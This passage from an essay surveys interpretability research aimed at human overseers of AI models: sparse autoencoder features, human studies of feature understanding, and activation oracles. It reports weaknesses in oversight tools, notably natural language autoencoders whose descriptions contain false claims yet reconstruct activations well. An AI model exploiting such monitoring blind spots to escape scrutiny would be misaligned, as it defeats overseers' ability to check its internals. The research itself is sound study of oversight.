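Later work shows that a description can fit a feature's strong activity well but its weak activity poorly. One of Bricken and colleagues' features responds to Arabic script, which a computer can easily identify. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the words and word fragments in their data, but 81% of those on which the feature was active. The share was 98% when activity was strong and only 25% when the feature was barely active. Even 25% is almost 200 times the overall rate, so weak activity is still evidence of Arabic script. But an overseer who assumed that any activity meant Arabic would usually be wrong about the weakest cases.

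The feature also failed to activate on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), where another feature was active instead. The team had chosen this feature because it was easy to check, so features that are harder to check may well do worse.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions of neurons over the neurons' whole range of activity. It used 100 neurons from each of two vision models and descriptions produced by five methods. For each description, online workers looked at 90 images and marked those that contained what it described. The researchers used these answers to estimate the correlation between the described property and the neuron's activity across all images. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. The five methods averaged between 0.12 and 0.19.

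The descriptions only partly explain these low scores. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, and the researchers could only partly correct for such mistakes. Neurons also often respond to several things, which a single phrase can't capture. The best method was the only one designed to fit a neuron's full range of activity. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect the other methods' descriptions were too specific because those methods focused on the examples that activated the neuron most strongly.

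### Features that change between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeatedly trained an autoencoder on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers it started with. In one case, with about 131,000 features from the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% appeared in both runs. They conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model really uses.

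Bricken and colleagues had been more optimistic. They trained two copies of their small model from different random starting points and found an Arabic feature in each. The activity of the two features had a correlation of 0.91. But they looked for counterparts to features they had picked for being clear, and such features may be among the ones that recur.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) help reconcile the two results. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording or spelling.

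Groups of unstable features can still represent something real. One person can describe positions in a field using north and east, and another can describe the same positions using north-east and north-west, even though none of their directions match. Similarly, two autoencoders can find the same small region of a model's activity and divide it differently. An overseer who learned names for one set of features would then find no exact equivalents in the other, even though the model had not changed.

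### Tests with people

Researchers who include people in studies of feature descriptions often want to know whether a language model can replace them as judges. In *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions about the activity of 30 features and agreed with GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. In *RouterInterp* (2026), which describes how a model routes text to its specialised parts, two people agreed with each other on 81% of cases and with a language model on 86%.

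Some of this agreement is due to chance. The kappa for the two people in *RouterInterp* was only 0.49, which implies that they would have agreed on about 62% of cases by chance. People and models also find the same features hard. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) asked both to spot the one text that did not belong among a feature's examples, without seeing a description of the feature. Across 56 features, people's accuracy correlated with the models' accuracy at up to 0.84. These results support using models to score descriptions in bulk, but they don't show how well an overseer would understand a feature after reading its description.

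In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) directly tested people's understanding of features from six vision models. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. For each feature, people saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, maps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

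| Vision model | Location score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All the location scores are well above chance, so people learned something about every model's features. But their confidence was a poor guide to how much they had learned. They were most confident about DINOv2, although its features had the lowest location score and people agreed least about what those features were. Asking overseers whether they understand a feature therefore can't replace testing them on it.

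Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier test, in which participants studied examples and chose which of two new images would activate a feature. They replaced the strongest examples with images from the middle of the range, which should have been almost useless. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, when guessing would give 50%. The participants may have ruled out the wrong image without knowing what the feature was. A fair test needs a comparison group that sees uninformative examples.

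Good descriptions seem to help. He and colleagues tested people on 50 features. Participants got an average of 43.67 right with the new descriptions and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's. But Neuronpedia's default descriptions come from a small, older language model, and its descriptions from newer models were much closer to He's in the automated tests.

A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people studied five examples of an image classifier's decisions and then predicted seven more. Those who also saw heat maps unrelated to the classifier's reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than those who saw no explanation.

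### Predicting behaviour from features

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did something closer to an overseer's job. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and studied how its behaviour changed during training. They fed its transcripts to a different model, Gemma, and looked for Gemma features that became more or less common. They then grouped similar features and wrote hypotheses such as "agents increasingly adopt imperial personas". They also had language models summarise the transcripts to produce other hypotheses.

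Thirty-two people then read pairs of short excerpts and chose the one from later in training. Each person judged five pairs without help and the same pairs again with a hypothesis. The 277 responses covered 18 hypotheses, 12 from features and 6 from summaries. The table shows a selection:

| Behaviour in the hypothesis | Source | Correct with the hypothesis | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
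| Dividing the map into "your area" and "my area" | Features | 100% | +52 |
| Focusing more on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Speaking like an emperor | Features | 83% | +35 |
| Offering explicit exchanges | Features | 46% | −2 |
| Negotiating in foreign languages | Features | 20% | −28 |
| Having less trouble with the game's tools | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

On average, accuracy rose by about 9 points with hypotheses from features and fell by 16.5 with those from summaries. Across all 18 hypotheses, the average change was less than one point. The results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain, because people gave only about eight responses with each one on display. The changes also all appear to be measured from the same overall baseline of 48%, so they don't account for some pairs being harder than others.

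People's opinions of the hypotheses did not predict how useful the hypotheses would be. Three developers of the training system had rated 90% of the summary hypotheses and 85% of the grouped-feature hypotheses as helpful, yet the summaries did much worse in the test. Like a label that feels explanatory, a hypothesis can be interesting without helping anyone decide a case. Yan and colleagues point out that the summaries described long-term strategy, which readers may not be able to recognise in a short excerpt.

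Results from language models didn't predict the results for people either. The hypothesis about foreign languages raised the models' accuracy on similar pairs by 34 points but lowered people's accuracy by 28. Some of the pairs people judged contained no foreign language. To find out whether a description helps overseers, researchers will have to test it with people.

### Putting activity directly into words

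Newer methods skip the list of features. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's activations. An overseer can ask an oracle a specific question instead of searching through features. However, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle's answers come with no indication of confidence. In He and colleagues' test with people, descriptions from oracles led to 31.67 correct answers out of 50, about the same as Neuronpedia's.

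Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list invented details and vagueness among the main problems with activation oracles. The source of a correct answer is also hard to identify, because an oracle may recover the original text from the activations and answer by reading it. The overseer then learns little about what the model did with the text.

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in writing instead of as a list of features. One language model, the verbaliser, turns the activations into text, and another, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from that text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the loss as the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the original activations and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. It also reports that the descriptions contain false claims about the text the original model was reading,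 and that the rate of false claims does not fall with training.

The loss rewards a description if the reconstructor can recover the activations from it, whether or not the description is true. Suppose the verbaliser mentions Vienna whenever a text is about a royal court. The reconstructor can learn that "Vienna" means a royal court and recover the activations well, even though the description misleads a human reader. This would resemble the odd synonyms that appeared in neologism learning, such as "lack" for a short answer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a warning from the method's inventors that nothing in the training forces descriptions to be faithful.

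*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this problem using 40 conversations. A model picked the true account of an activation over accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one to four false claims, the model picked the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The descriptions could therefore identify an activation almost perfectly and still be nearly useless for checking a particular claim about it, which is what an overseer usually needs to do.

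More training does not always improve descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions could reveal problems such as a hint misleading the model or the model making something up without saying so. Performance improved early in training but sometimes declined later. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Training the verbaliser instead to convey the range of activations that would fit a description kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

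### Models as teachers

Another proposal is to have the model teach its users. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) calls for conversations in which the model tracks what the user knows and misunderstands and adjusts its explanations, while the user learns how the model works. Like a good human teacher, the model could then respond to a learner's mistakes, which a fixed list of descriptions cannot do.

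*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the explanation then depends on the path of the conversation. Two overseers who ask different questions may get different accounts, and researchers will find it hard to reproduce either. A model's fluent explanation may also not match the process that produced its answer. Someone learning chick sexing from a human teacher can at least check the lesson against the bird, but an overseer learning from a model needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as predictions about the model's behaviour on new inputs.

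### How far the comparison with human learning goes

Much of what helps people learn other categories should also help overseers learn model features. Overseers need varied examples, including texts that activate the feature only weakly, and similar texts that do not activate it. They also need feedback, which a computer can provide instantly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for example, people learned to predict a simulated AI's decisions by seeing the actual decision after each guess.

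An overseer's task is in one way easier than that of a chick sexer or a pathologist, who must see the feature for themselves. Software can measure a model feature exactly and display the result, but the overseer must still work out what the measurement means.

Describing a feature to an overseer is difficult because the feature has no appearance of its own. A pathologist can see tumour cells next to fat, but an overseer sees only texts and numbers, and any set of texts has many things in common. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a user who was exploring features related to superheroes and became interested in a nearby one, which turned out to respond to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. Examples drawn only from superhero films could not have revealed this.

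Overseers can look for such cases by writing their own. In the user study for *Semantic Regexes* (2025), people wrote phrases that should match a feature's description and others that should not. Running phrases like these through the model would show whether the overseer's idea of the feature makes correct predictions, and would reveal mistakes that ready-made examples might never expose.

Chick sexers who disagreed could cut the bird open, but overseers have no outside fact to settle what a feature means. Measurements can show whether the feature was active, but not whether "superheroes" or "film franchises" is the right name for it. A new text may rule out one name and leave several others that fit equally well. The right name can also depend on how strong the activity must be to count, since "Arabic script" may fit a feature's strong activity very well but be doubtful for its weakest.

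The feature's effects offer some independent evidence. Bricken and colleagues raised the activity of features and found that the model's output matched their interpretations of those features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) uses such effects to write the descriptions themselves. But the inputs that activate a feature and the effects it has on the output may call for different descriptions, and an overseer may need both.

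Unlike chick sexers, overseers have too many features to learn them all. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people took an average of 25 minutes to study examples of two features, one for bare tree branches and one for water, and predict how active each feature would be in other images. At that rate, one person would need about 208,000 hours to study a million features, or roughly a century of full-time work. Someone therefore has to choose a small selection for overseers to learn, based on which features matter for their decisions.

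What overseers learn may also go out of date. A Russian speaker can use the same two words for blue for a lifetime, but developers may replace a model within months, and even a new autoencoder for the same model can divide its activity differently. The features most worth teaching are therefore the ones that reappear across training runs and affect what the model does. After any retraining, developers should run the old teaching examples through the new system and check whether each feature still responds to them. If a feature doesn't, overseers need to stop using its name.
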